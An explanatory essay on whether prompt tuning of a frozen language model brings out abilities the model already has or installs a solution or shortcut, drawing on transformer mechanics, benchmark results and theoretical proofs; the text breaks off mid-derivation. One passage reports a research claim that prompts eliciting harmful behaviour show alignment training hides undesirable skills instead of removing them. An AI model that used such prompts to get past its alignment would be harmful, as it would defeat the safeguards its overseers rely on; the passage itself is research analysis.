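# Does prompt tuning unlock abilities in a frozen language model or install a shortcut?

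## What prompt tuning is and what is in dispute

Prompt tuning adapts a language model to a task by training a short sequence of input vectors while all the model's weights stay fixed. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced it as a less resource-intensive alternative to retraining the whole model. The trained vectors are placed before the user's text, where a written instruction would normally go, but they need not match any words.

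A model often scores far higher on the task with such vectors than without them. Researchers disagree about what the improvement shows. The model may already have had the ability, with the vectors only bringing it out. Or the vectors may carry the solution themselves, or lead the model to do something easier that happens to score well. The answer matters to anyone who uses test scores to judge what a model can do.

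### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) first applied to machine translation. A transformer works on numbers, so a preliminary step splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table. The table holds one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The original transformer used embeddings of 512 numbers; the largest model in the 2021 prompt-tuning experiments used 4,096. The model also adds information about each token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

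The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. In the attention step the model multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can see, and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

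$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a model might give "trophy" a large weight when it updates the vector for "it". Each layer runs several of these attention operations in parallel (eight in the original design), each with its own matrices. The feed-forward step then multiplies each vector by another matrix, sets any negative numbers in the result to zero, and multiplies that by a second matrix.

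After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a passage, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The dispute over prompt tuning depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the entries in the model's embedding table and all its matrices, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the vectors the model computes from a particular input to make a prediction. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights, though it still computes new activations for each input.

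### Training the prompt

Suppose the task is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 9,427 examples for training. Prompt tuning then goes as follows.

1. Create k vectors of the same length as the model's embeddings. Their starting values can be random, or copies of the embeddings of real words.
2. Put these vectors in front of the embedded passage and question, and run the frozen model on the whole sequence.
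3. Compute the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability and large when it does not.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss back through all the frozen layers, and use it to adjust the k vectors and nothing else.
5. Repeat with more examples. Lester and colleagues did so for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the prompt P that solves

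$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{(X,Y)}\log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\left(Y \mid [P;X]\right)$$

where θ stands for the frozen weights, X for an input, Y for its right answer, and [P; X] for the prompt followed by the input. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the same sort of sum, but over θ and without any P.

A prompt of 5 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 20,480 trained numbers. The frozen model has about 11 billion weights, or more than 500,000 for every number in the prompt. An operator can therefore keep one copy of the model and a small file for each task.

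### Text prompts, prefix tuning and LoRA

Like a soft prompt, a written prompt changes the model's activations without changing its weights. Its vectors must come from the embedding table, so each position has only as many options as the vocabulary has tokens, while a soft prompt's vectors can take any values. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a neural network accepts arbitrary vectors of the right length and produces a prediction from them just as it does from real tokens. Because the trained vectors need not match any token, people cannot read a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to each trained vector and found sensible clusters, such as several forms of "technology", but the prompts made little sense as sequences.

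Prompt tuning trains vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute everything that follows from them. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) instead trained the activations at the prompt's positions directly, in every layer. Their method worked better on the fairly small models they used. When GPT-2 Medium described restaurants from tables of facts, ten trained vectors at the input scored 62.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts, while a full prefix scored 69.7. Li and Liang accordingly ranked prefixes as the most expressive method, followed by input vectors and then text prompts.

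LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains additions to the weights. It keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million entries, while B and A at width 16 have only 131,072 in total. W itself does not change, but the layer now applies a different function to its input. Lester and colleagues pointed out that adapters, the wider family of methods that includes LoRA, change the function that acts on the input, whereas a soft prompt changes only what that function receives.

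*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, explains why LoRA is also easier to train than a soft prompt. Both methods send the gradient back through every layer. LoRA has parameters to adjust at each layer, whereas a soft prompt is at the input, so the gradient must pass through the whole network before it reaches anything it can change.

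### The 2021 results and present use

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, in five sizes from 77 million to 11 billion weights. They used SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight English comprehension tasks that includes BoolQ. Retraining all the weights worked clearly better than prompt tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and had closed at 11 billion weights.

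GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, had scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with written prompts and a few worked examples. The largest T5 scored 89.3 when fully retrained and averaged 90.5 when frozen and given tuned prompts. The 90.5 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the development set, which the researchers also used to choose when to stop training. The effect is still clearly large, since even the 783-million-weight T5 with a tuned prompt beat GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger.

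In Lester and colleagues' experiments, the largest model did well with a prompt of a single vector. They took this to suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to reach a given behaviour, as one would expect if the ability were already there. But they also found the names of the answer categories among the nearest neighbours of the trained vectors, even when training had started from random values, and inferred that the prompts were storing the possible answers. A prompt also has to get the model to answer in the right format. Before extra training on ordinary text, several mid-sized T5 models never learned to output a legal answer on many tasks, so they scored zero on those tasks regardless of whether they could work out the answer.

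Five years later, practitioners mostly use LoRA. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared seven parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on 27 datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Four of its conditions correspond to the distinctions above.

| Condition | What training changes | Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | Nothing | 0 | about 57 |
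| Prompt tuning | 100 vectors at the input | 409,600 | 50.0 |
| Prefix tuning | Activations at 32 positions in every layer | 34,177,536 | 45.9 |
| LoRA | Additions to weight matrices | 14,680,064 | 80.1 |

The prefix-tuning count includes a helper network that generates the prefix.

On average, the model did worse with prompt tuning than with an instruction alone. This result reflects how the soft prompts were trained more than what they can hold. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for all methods and did little to adjust the settings for each one. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, with a different optimiser. With some of the soft prompts, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, likewise describe the method as slow to converge and sensitive to its starting values. Low scores from a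 tuned prompt are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

IBM is withdrawing support for prompt tuning on its watsonx platform. According to the help page *Prompt tuning*, the method "is deprecated and will be removed in the future". By July 2025 the same notice was on IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune*, which also lists models for LoRA. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of adaptation methods, describes soft prompts as small and easy to remove, but criticizes them for giving coarse control and still requiring equipment for training.

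Researchers continue to find uses for soft prompts, often because the model itself stays unchanged. *SPADE* (2026) trains one soft prompt on human writing and another on AI writing, then classifies a new text by which prompt makes it more probable. In the Carnegie Mellon and Apple study, one to three vectors, trained on ten labelled pictures per domain, enabled a frozen vision-language model to locate objects in specialised images. This may not be teaching, and the study's title rejects that description. The vectors contained 7,168 numbers on average and matched the performance of the best of six LoRA settings, which trained 174.6 million.

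The advice in Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the guide to a popular software library, tends toward the same view. It tells users to try written prompts first, then trained prompts if the model can do the task, and adapters if prompts are not enough. This is sensible engineering, but it assumes that trained prompts draw on abilities the model already has, which is the point in dispute.

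### Selection, installation and shortcut

The frozen weights define a function $f_\theta$ that turns any sequence of vectors into a prediction. Lester and colleagues correctly wrote that prompt tuning works by "leaving the function fixed". But the BoolQ score measures a different function, $g_P(X)=f_\theta([P;X])$, which takes only the passage and question as input and changes whenever P does. So the unchanged weights don't show where the solution came from. A computer's processor also stays the same when it runs a new accounting program, which doesn't show that it could already do accounts. Whether a transformer can be programmed this way depends on the algebra of attention, which limits what a prefix can do.

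An analogy helps distinguish the possibilities. Let a test candidate stand for the frozen model and a small card of notes for the soft prompt. Each question on her multiple-choice test gives only a number, such as 68, and four other numbers to choose from. The test is meant to measure whether she can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, but she isn't told this, and she does no better than chance. An examiner then gives her the card, which she will forget once the test is over. He has written it in a code only she can read, by trying changes on past tests and keeping those that raised her score. With the card, she scores 90%.

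The card might say "Fahrenheit to Celsius". She learned the conversion at school and needed only to know that the test called for it. This illustrates *selection*, in which the prompt makes the model use a skill it already has. Her skill before the card arrived corresponds to a *latent ability*, which the frozen weights already implement but ordinary prompts do not bring out.

Or she has never heard of either scale, and the card reads "subtract 32, multiply by 5, divide by 9". This is *installation*, where the prompt itself carries the information that solves the task. A card listing the answers to common questions would also be installation.

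The card could also say "pick the smallest number", which works because the test's author tends to make the right answer the smallest of the four. This is a *shortcut*, a simpler rule or familiar task that raises the score without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. She will still score well on papers the examiner kept back for checking, as long as the same author wrote them.

Selection, installation and shortcuts can overlap, because the first two describe where a solution comes from and a shortcut describes what gets solved. She could compare numbers before she saw any card, so "pick the smallest number" selects an old skill and is also a shortcut. The line between selection and installation is blurry too, since the conversion formula is useless to someone who cannot multiply. Cards differ in how much of the solution they supply. A prompt's size only loosely limits how much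 it can supply. At 16 bits per number, 20,480 numbers fill about 41 kilobytes, the length of a long essay in plain text, which is ample room for a conversion rule if the model can extract it.

Two studies found evidence that tuned vectors can raise a score without any help from pretraining. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could turn even untrained transformers into good predictors of coin flips. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prefix on a GPT-2 with random weights scored well above chance on linguistic tests, apparently because it had learned which answer was most common. Results like these are why researchers use the random-weights control, which repeats the tuning on an untrained copy of the model.

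The score alone is not enough to tell whether prompt tuning selected an ability the model already had or installed something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point about fine-tuning in general in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and training can improve both. The difference matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more of both.

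A different exam paper would help show whether the candidate was using knowledge she already had or a shortcut from her card. If the right answer is no longer the smallest number, the rule "pick the smallest number" fails. If the questions require converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, a candidate who learned both conversions at school needs only a new heading on her card, while one who relied on the formula needs either a new formula or enough algebra to rearrange the old one.

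## The case that a learned prompt selects abilities the model already has

In pretraining text, "I didn't enjoy the movie" can be followed by the rest of a review, a label marking the sentence as negative or a French translation. A model trained on all of these can produce any of them, but the sentence alone does not show which one a user wants. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use this example in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to explain why trained prompts are effective. On their account, a prompt pushes the model toward one of the things it can already do, without adding knowledge, and the score rises because the model stops doing the others.

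Petrov and colleagues based their expectation on how attention works. A prefix draws some attention away from the input, but within the same layer it cannot change relative attention, the ratios between the weights a model gives to the parts of its input. A prefix should therefore fail on a task that requires the model to attend to its input in a new order, and succeed where the model already has a suitable attention pattern. To check this, they trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew every task each model had seen. They then froze the models and used prefix tuning because it is more expressive than prompt tuning.

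### Sorting, adding and counting

The simplest model had one layer and one attention head. Petrov and colleagues trained it on random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, until it sorted 91% of test sequences without a mistake. Then they tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, but a prefix of one vector averaged 0% over ten runs.

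The trained model attended to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this by changing the matrices that produce queries and keys. The prefix left the head's relative attention to the input digits unchanged. Given 2601463012, the fine-tuned model correctly began its answer with 664322110. The model with the prefix began with 000133333, which is not a rearrangement of the input digits.

A second model, with one layer and four attention heads, learned four tasks in equal proportion: sort the digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add 1 to each, and add 2 to each. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model scored about 25% on each. One trained vector raised its score on a chosen task to between 90% and 98% and lowered its scores on the other three to 1% or less. The model already had the attention patterns that all four tasks need, since one head attended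 first to the large digits, another attended first to the small ones, and two went through the digits in order.

Tuning nearly quadrupled the model's score only by selecting abilities it already had. Before tuning, the model lacked only the answer to a question with four possible answers, which is two bits of information.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention step works on all four tasks in parallel and writes the results to different parts of the vector it passes on, and that the feed-forward step then selects one. They describe the prefix as a "task selector" because it adds to that vector and biases the selection. To support this, they examined the attention output at the last input digit, where the task has to be settled. Across ten inputs, the outputs had no visible relation to the task the model went on to perform when there was no prefix, but formed one cluster per task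 when the prefixes were added. The clusters show that the prefixes separate the activations by task, but not how the feed-forward step uses the difference.

Trained prompts also help with tasks that a model was never trained on, which pure selection does not explain. Petrov and colleagues proposed that such tasks combine skills from pretraining. They trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and then trained prefixes of 12 vectors for two new ones. On the first, which was to sort the digits in ascending order and add 1 to each, the prefix raised the model's score from 0% to 93%. On the second, which was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1, the score with the prefix was only 1%. Two transformer layers with two heads are enough to do this counting exactly, but none of the four original tasks had required the model to find matching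 digits and count them.

To rule out too few trained parameters as the explanation, Petrov and colleagues took a four-layer model with the same pretraining and gave LoRA exactly as many trained parameters as a 12-vector prefix has. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task and the prefix reached 0%.

The comparison shows that the prefix did not fail because it had too few trained values, but it also complicates the explanation. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward steps, so the matrices that produce queries, keys and values did not change. Those matrices were evidently good enough for counting once they received different vectors, so new attention weights were not necessary. The prefix failed to bring about that change in the processing between attention steps.

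The failure at counting is also weaker evidence than the failure at sorting. In a deeper model, a prefix at one layer can alter the attention in the next, so gradient descent may have missed a solution.

### Prompting as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view from probability theory. Suppose the training data come from many tasks, with each sequence belonging to one of them. To predict well, a model has to work out from the tokens so far which task it is facing. The best possible predictor does this by Bayes' rule. If τ stands for the task, its forecast for the next token is

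$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau$$

The ideal predictor averages the predictions that would be right for each task, weighted by how probable each task is given the tokens so far. A network trained to minimise its prediction error approaches this ideal if it is expressive enough and its training converges.

A prompt comes at the start of the sequence, so such a predictor uses it as evidence to update the probabilities of the tasks. Prompt tuning then searches for the evidence that moves the most probability to the target task. Genewein and colleagues sketch a proof that an optimal prompt exists if the target is a single task that had a non-zero probability in pretraining. A long enough prompt then concentrates nearly all the probability on that task, and the model predicts about as well as one built for it alone.

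They also derive two limits. If the target is a mixture of several tasks, there may be no optimal prompt, because evidence tends to concentrate probability on one task. If the target requires behaviour unlike any task in pretraining, no evidence can raise its probability above zero.

Take a model pretrained on flips of many coins, whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal forecast of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. Before any flips this gives one half. Now let the target be a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and put 100 flips with 20 heads in front of the input:

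$$\frac{20+1}{100+2}=\frac{21}{102}\approx 0.21$$

The forecast is nearly right and stable. One more head moves it only to 22/103, still about 0.21, whereas without the prefix one head moves it from 0.5 to 0.67. If the prefix had 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the forecast would start at 0.2006.

Now suppose that half of the target sequences come from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from a coin with bias 0.8. The ideal forecast starts at 0.5. After one head there is an 80% chance that the sequence comes from the second coin, so the forecast should jump to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No prefix of real flips makes the model behave like this throughout a sequence. After h heads in n flips, the probability of each bias θ is proportional to

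$$\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}$$

This curve has a single peak, at h/n, but the target has two, at 0.2 and 0.8. A prefix with 20 heads in 100 flips gives good forecasts for the 0.2 coin but forecasts that are far too low for the 0.8 coin. A prefix with 50 heads in 100 gives the right first forecast, but after one more head the forecast is 52/103, or 0.50, because the flips so far suggest a fair coin. Using no prefix is better, but after 8 heads in 10 flips the forecast is still 0.75 when it should be almost exactly 0.80.

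Genewein and colleagues ran both cases on a one-layer transformer and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. They pretrained each network on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then trained soft prompts of six vectors on sequences of 50 flips. On the single coin, both networks matched the ideal predictor, and the prompts got only slightly worse on sequences four times as long as those used in tuning. The researchers also tried every possible prefix of six real flips. None was good enough, because under Laplace's rule six flips with no heads give a forecast of 1/8 and six with one head give 2/8. Neither matches the correct forecast of 0.2, and a few further flips would change either one a lot. Six trained vectors can evidently put a model in a state that would take far more than six real flips to reach.

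On the mixture of two coins, the soft prompt improved the predictions but did not make them ideal, even with 25 vectors. LoRA and full retraining reached the ideal on the transformer. With the right prompt, the model can predict either coin well, so it was not missing a skill in any ordinary sense. But the prompt could not limit the possibilities behind its predictions to those two coins.

The single-coin case also shows that selection and installation can be hard to tell apart. For a coin known to have bias 0.2, the whole solution is to forecast 0.2 every time, and the prompt supplies that number. The model contributes a general ability to turn evidence about a coin into a forecast. Someone who thinks the number is the hard part could call this installation.

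The Bayesian account does not predict one of Petrov and colleagues' results. Their 40-layer model had learned four tasks, none of which was sorting followed by adding. An ideal predictor that allowed for only those four tasks would give the combination zero probability whatever the prompt, yet the prefix reached 93%. Real networks can apparently reuse parts of what they learned as well as whole tasks. A prefix has separate vectors at every layer, so it may be able to favour sorting in some layers and adding in others. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens, not trained vectors.

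The limits also depend on which tasks the model considers possible. If pretraining had included only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal heads and tails would leave both equally probable, so a prompt could produce the mixture of those two. At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues consider a universal predictor, which gives some probability to every process that a computer could simulate. A suitable prompt can bring it as close as desired to any such process, though the prompt may have to be very long. For a model with that range, selecting a task is hardly different from running a program written in the prompt.

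### The objection that the models are tiny

A one-layer transformer that sorts digits is very different from a commercial language model. Genewein and colleagues reply that small models let them control the training data exactly and compare a network with the mathematically best predictor, which is not possible with a large language model. They add that a limit on ideal predictors should hold at any scale, and that models get closer to the ideal as they improve. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not show where the limits fall for a particular large model. Genewein and colleagues concede that substantially new tasks may be hard to identify at that scale, because nobody has an explicit list of the tasks in pretraining.

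Petrov and colleagues concede that they "mostly considered simple toy problems" and leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained transformers. They also weakened their claims between versions. In October 2023, they called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and wrote that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the abstract published in 2024, they called the methods "potentially less expressive" and wrote that they "may not be able to" learn such tasks. Their sorting and counting results stayed the same, but by then they had also proved that a prefix can make a transformer with specially chosen weights approximate any function from one sequence to another.

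Petrov and colleagues softened a conclusion about safety in the same way. They first wrote that prompts cannot steer a model toward new harmful behaviour, and later that prompts "might be unable" to. If prompts only select existing skills, then a prompt that gets a model to behave harmfully shows that the skill was already in the weights. From successful attacks of this kind, they infer that current alignment training hides undesirable skills without removing them. The inference is only as strong as its premise, because an attack that supplied the harmful procedure itself would show much less about the weights.

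Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix-Tuning+*, accept the attention limit for shallow transformers but dispute that it carries over to large models. They found that prefix tuning changed attention patterns considerably in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a much deeper model with 7 billion weights. The prefix still performed poorly, scoring 61.3% on DBpedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, compared with 90.1% for LoRA. They blame a trade-off in which a long prefix crowds out the input and a short one has too little influence. A chat model of this size can very probably tell an entry about a company from one about a plant. If so, a trained prefix does not always bring out an ability the model already has.

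### Asking a vision-language model

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests object finding with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 20 collections of images with ten labelled pictures each. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the boxes a model draws around objects match the labelled ones. The last column gives the scores for Grounding DINO, a model built for locating objects, after training on the same pictures.

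| Images | Qwen, object names only | Qwen, soft prompt | Qwen, best LoRA | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 6.4 | 9.0 | 20.2 | 40.6 |
| Documents | 7.5 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| Plants and animals | 25.0 | 27.7 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Industrial | 8.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 41.0 |
| Medical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 35.3 |
| Sports | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 30.8 |
| Other | 9.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| All 20 collections | 10.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 35.7 |

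The Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers argue that ten pictures contain a few dozen labelled boxes, enough to indicate what to look for but too few to set millions of weights. On this reading, the soft prompt matched LoRA because the useful knowledge was already in the model. Written prompts drew on less of that knowledge. Adding instructions by hand scored 11.3, and the best automatic search for a written prompt scored 12.5.

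Neither the soft prompt nor LoRA achieved anything on the medical images, and the researchers conclude that Qwen lacks the knowledge. The selection view would also predict this result, but the argument is partly circular, because the low scores are the evidence that the knowledge is missing. A separate test of what Qwen knows about such images would make the argument stronger.

Grounding DINO's results weaken the claim that ten pictures are too few to teach a model. Training raised its average score from 17.3 to 35.7, and its score on medical images from 0.4 to 35.3. The model may have been drawing on abilities it already had, but the pictures clearly contain enough information for large gains.

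The averages are equal, but scores on individual collections differ. On aerial images, LoRA scored more than twice as high as the soft prompt, so changing the weights brought out or added something that the prompt did not. The soft prompt did better on sports. These are single runs, and scores varied by 20% to 28% when the researchers repeated the training from other starting points. That variation could explain small gaps, but the gap on aerial images is too large. On a different model, Gemma-4-12B, soft prompts raised the average over eight collections by only 0.8 points.

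The researchers also examined what the trained vectors represented. When the question omitted the object's name, the vectors resembled image patches showing that object, so the prompt supplied the missing information. When the question included the name, the vectors did not resemble the object and seemed to work as general instructions. The same method can thus supply information or direct the model to use what it has, depending on what the rest of the input leaves out.

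A robotics experiment fits the selection view less well. The researchers trained vectors for π0.5, a model that controls a robot, using ten demonstrations of each of three kitchen tasks. Success rose from 5% to 23% at moving an object into a cabinet and from 5% to 32% at turning on a tap, but fell from 30% to 22% at opening a drawer. If a prompt brings out existing skill, the drawer task should have been the easiest to improve, because the model was already best at it. Stopping the training early raised success at that task to 45%, but LoRA reached 67% to 78%. The researchers describe the prompt as an override, a fixed change to the input that can displace good behaviour as well as bad.

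### Soft tokens for separate skills

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, train soft prompts for single skills and insert them into a sentence like new words. They first looked for ordinary words that already work this way. They showed several open models three examples of XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ, and asked for the next answer. Adding the word "XOR" helped substantially more than adding a definition. Neither the name nor a definition helped with XNOR, which gives 1 if the bits are the same. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, and Berthon and colleagues infer that frequent use in pretraining ties a word to a procedure. If so, a familiar word can select a skill that a full description does not bring out.

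For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on seven operations on strings of digits. These included sorting, reversing, adding 1, and an operation called POL, which replaces odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. They then froze the model and trained 20 vectors for each of two other operations. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so 472 becomes 101.

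Berthon and colleagues trained on examples that mixed the new operation with old ones but always left one old operation out, then tested the new operation with the omitted one. The model was right 72% of the time for SHIFT and 85% for INV-POL, averaged over the choice of omitted operation. LoRA was nearly perfect on the combinations it had trained on but did worst of all the methods on the new ones. The vectors for the two new operations, trained separately, also worked when both operations appeared in the same problem. With more than 20 vectors, accuracy fell on the new pairings but stayed near perfect on familiar ones. A longer prompt apparently has room to fit the particular combinations in its training data, so it relies less on what the model can already do with an operation.

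Berthon and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary language. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was poor at writing short texts that illustrate two forms of argument, *modus ponens* and the statistical syllogism, even when given a definition and an example of each. They trained a set of vectors for each form on 300 texts that GPT-5 had written. With both sets in the prompt, the model usually used both forms in one text, as judged by GPT-5, although no training example had required both.

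Berthon and colleagues present these results as learning new skills without changing the weights, but the vectors may have combined two operations the model could already perform, as Petrov and colleagues' prefix did with sorting and adding. Adding 1 to a digit switches it between odd and even, so adding 1 to each digit and then applying POL gives the same answer as INV-POL: 472 becomes 583, and 583 becomes 101.

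SHIFT is harder to explain in this way. For strings of three or more digits, no sequence of the seven operations moves every digit along by one place. Either the vectors supplied the procedure, or Qwen had learned something close to it from ordinary text before its training on digits. The second explanation fits better with Berthon and colleagues' expectation that prompt tuning works only when a new task is "not too different" from pretraining and the weights already contain the necessary circuits. Repeating the experiment on a copy of Qwen trained on the seven operations but never on ordinary text would help to decide between the two.

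## The case that a learned prompt supplies the solution itself

The SHIFT result leaves open whether 20 trained vectors gave Qwen a procedure it lacked. Several proofs show that a prompt can hold the complete solution to a task, in some cases even when the model's weights are random. There is much less evidence that gradient descent finds such prompts in real language models.

### A lookup table in one vector

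Petrov and colleagues, whose experiments favour selection, also gave the simplest example of installation. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a task that replaces A with C, B with A, C with D, and D with B. Number the tokens 1 to 4, write down the number of each answer in order, and divide by four:

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{4}{4},\ \tfrac{2}{4}\right)$$

This list is the soft prompt, a single vector of four numbers. Petrov and colleagues designed a small transformer, with one attention layer and a three-layer feed-forward network, that retrieves the vector and selects the entry for the user's token. If the user enters C, the model selects the third entry, 4/4, and outputs token 4, which is D.

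For a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V tasks of this kind. One soft-prompt vector can specify any of them, while a text prompt of one token can specify at most V. With four tokens, for example, there are 4⁴ = 256 tasks, and a one-token text prompt can specify at most four. Longer answers need a longer soft prompt, and longer inputs need a deeper model.

The weights are the same for all 256 tasks, so everything that distinguishes one task from another is in the prompt. The weights contribute only the ability to look up an entry, which Petrov and colleagues built in by hand. They write that real transformers do not behave like this. The design also needs a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary, but LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and vectors of only 4,096 numbers.

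They did test whether LLaMA-7B could use the extra freedom that a vector has over a token. Prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens, the model produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 different ten-token continuations. A trained model can therefore produce text in response to a vector that it would not produce in response to any one token, but this is still very far from being able to store an arbitrary table.

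### Transformers designed for prompting

In 2023, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. For any required accuracy, they can construct one fixed transformer that, with the right prompt, approximates any sequence-to-sequence function, provided there is a limit on how fast the function's output changes as its input changes.

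The proof relies on rounding. Suppose the input and the output are each one number between 0 and 1, rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. Each of the ten possible inputs can have any of ten outputs, so there are 10¹⁰ possible functions. Wang and colleagues number the functions, put the number of the desired function in the prompt, and construct a transformer that applies the function with that number. The number can be written with ten digits, one for the output at each input, so the prompt is again a lookup table.

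Such tables grow quickly. If an input is two vectors of two numbers each, there are 10,000 possible rounded inputs, and each needs four output numbers. A prompt that can specify any table of this size must hold 40,000 digits, which takes 20,000 vectors.

Petrov and colleagues' later proof for prefixes requires less. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) report in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* that it needs only one attention head and a number of layers proportional to the length of the input. They caution that such a guarantee does not imply that training would find the prefix. Some other designs are impractical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a construction by Hu and colleagues would need a prompt larger than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short input-output pairs.

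Some of these prompts work more like programs than tables. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, describe a 2025 design by Nakada and colleagues in which the prompt makes a transformer imitate a separate neural network. Hsu and Lai also point out that each of the earlier proofs relies on particular weights, with no guarantee that training would produce weights like them.

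### Random weights and stored examples

Hsu and Lai prove a similar result without special weights. Their model has a single attention head in a single layer, with no feed-forward step, and every weight can be a random draw from a normal distribution. It takes a point x and returns one number. They show that, with probability 1, the random weights allow prompts that make the model approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. The function must be defined on a smooth, bounded shape, such as the surface of a sphere, and it must meet a Hölder condition for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1:

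$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^{\alpha}$$

This rules out sudden jumps.

The prompt works by storing data. Each vector holds one example, a point $x_i$ and its value $y_i$. Attention then averages the stored values, with most of the weight on the points nearest to the input. Statisticians have known this average since 1964 as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)}$$

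The bandwidth h sets how quickly a stored point loses influence with distance.

Take the function f(x) = x², with stored points at 0, 0.5 and 1 and a bandwidth of 0.25. To estimate f(0.5), the point at 0.5 gets a weight of 1. The other two are 0.5 away, so each gets a weight of exp(−0.25/0.125) = e⁻², or about 0.135. The estimate is

$$\hat f(0.5)=\frac{0.135\times 0+1\times 0.25+0.135\times 1}{0.135+1+0.135}\approx 0.30$$

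The true value is 0.25. The estimate is too high because the value at 1 is further above 0.25 than the value at 0 is below it. With five evenly spaced points and half the bandwidth, the estimate improves to 0.26.

To make attention compute this average, Hsu and Lai expand the exponent. For a single input number x it equals

$$-\frac{x^2}{2h^2}+\frac{x_i}{h^2}\,x-\frac{x_i^2}{2h^2}$$

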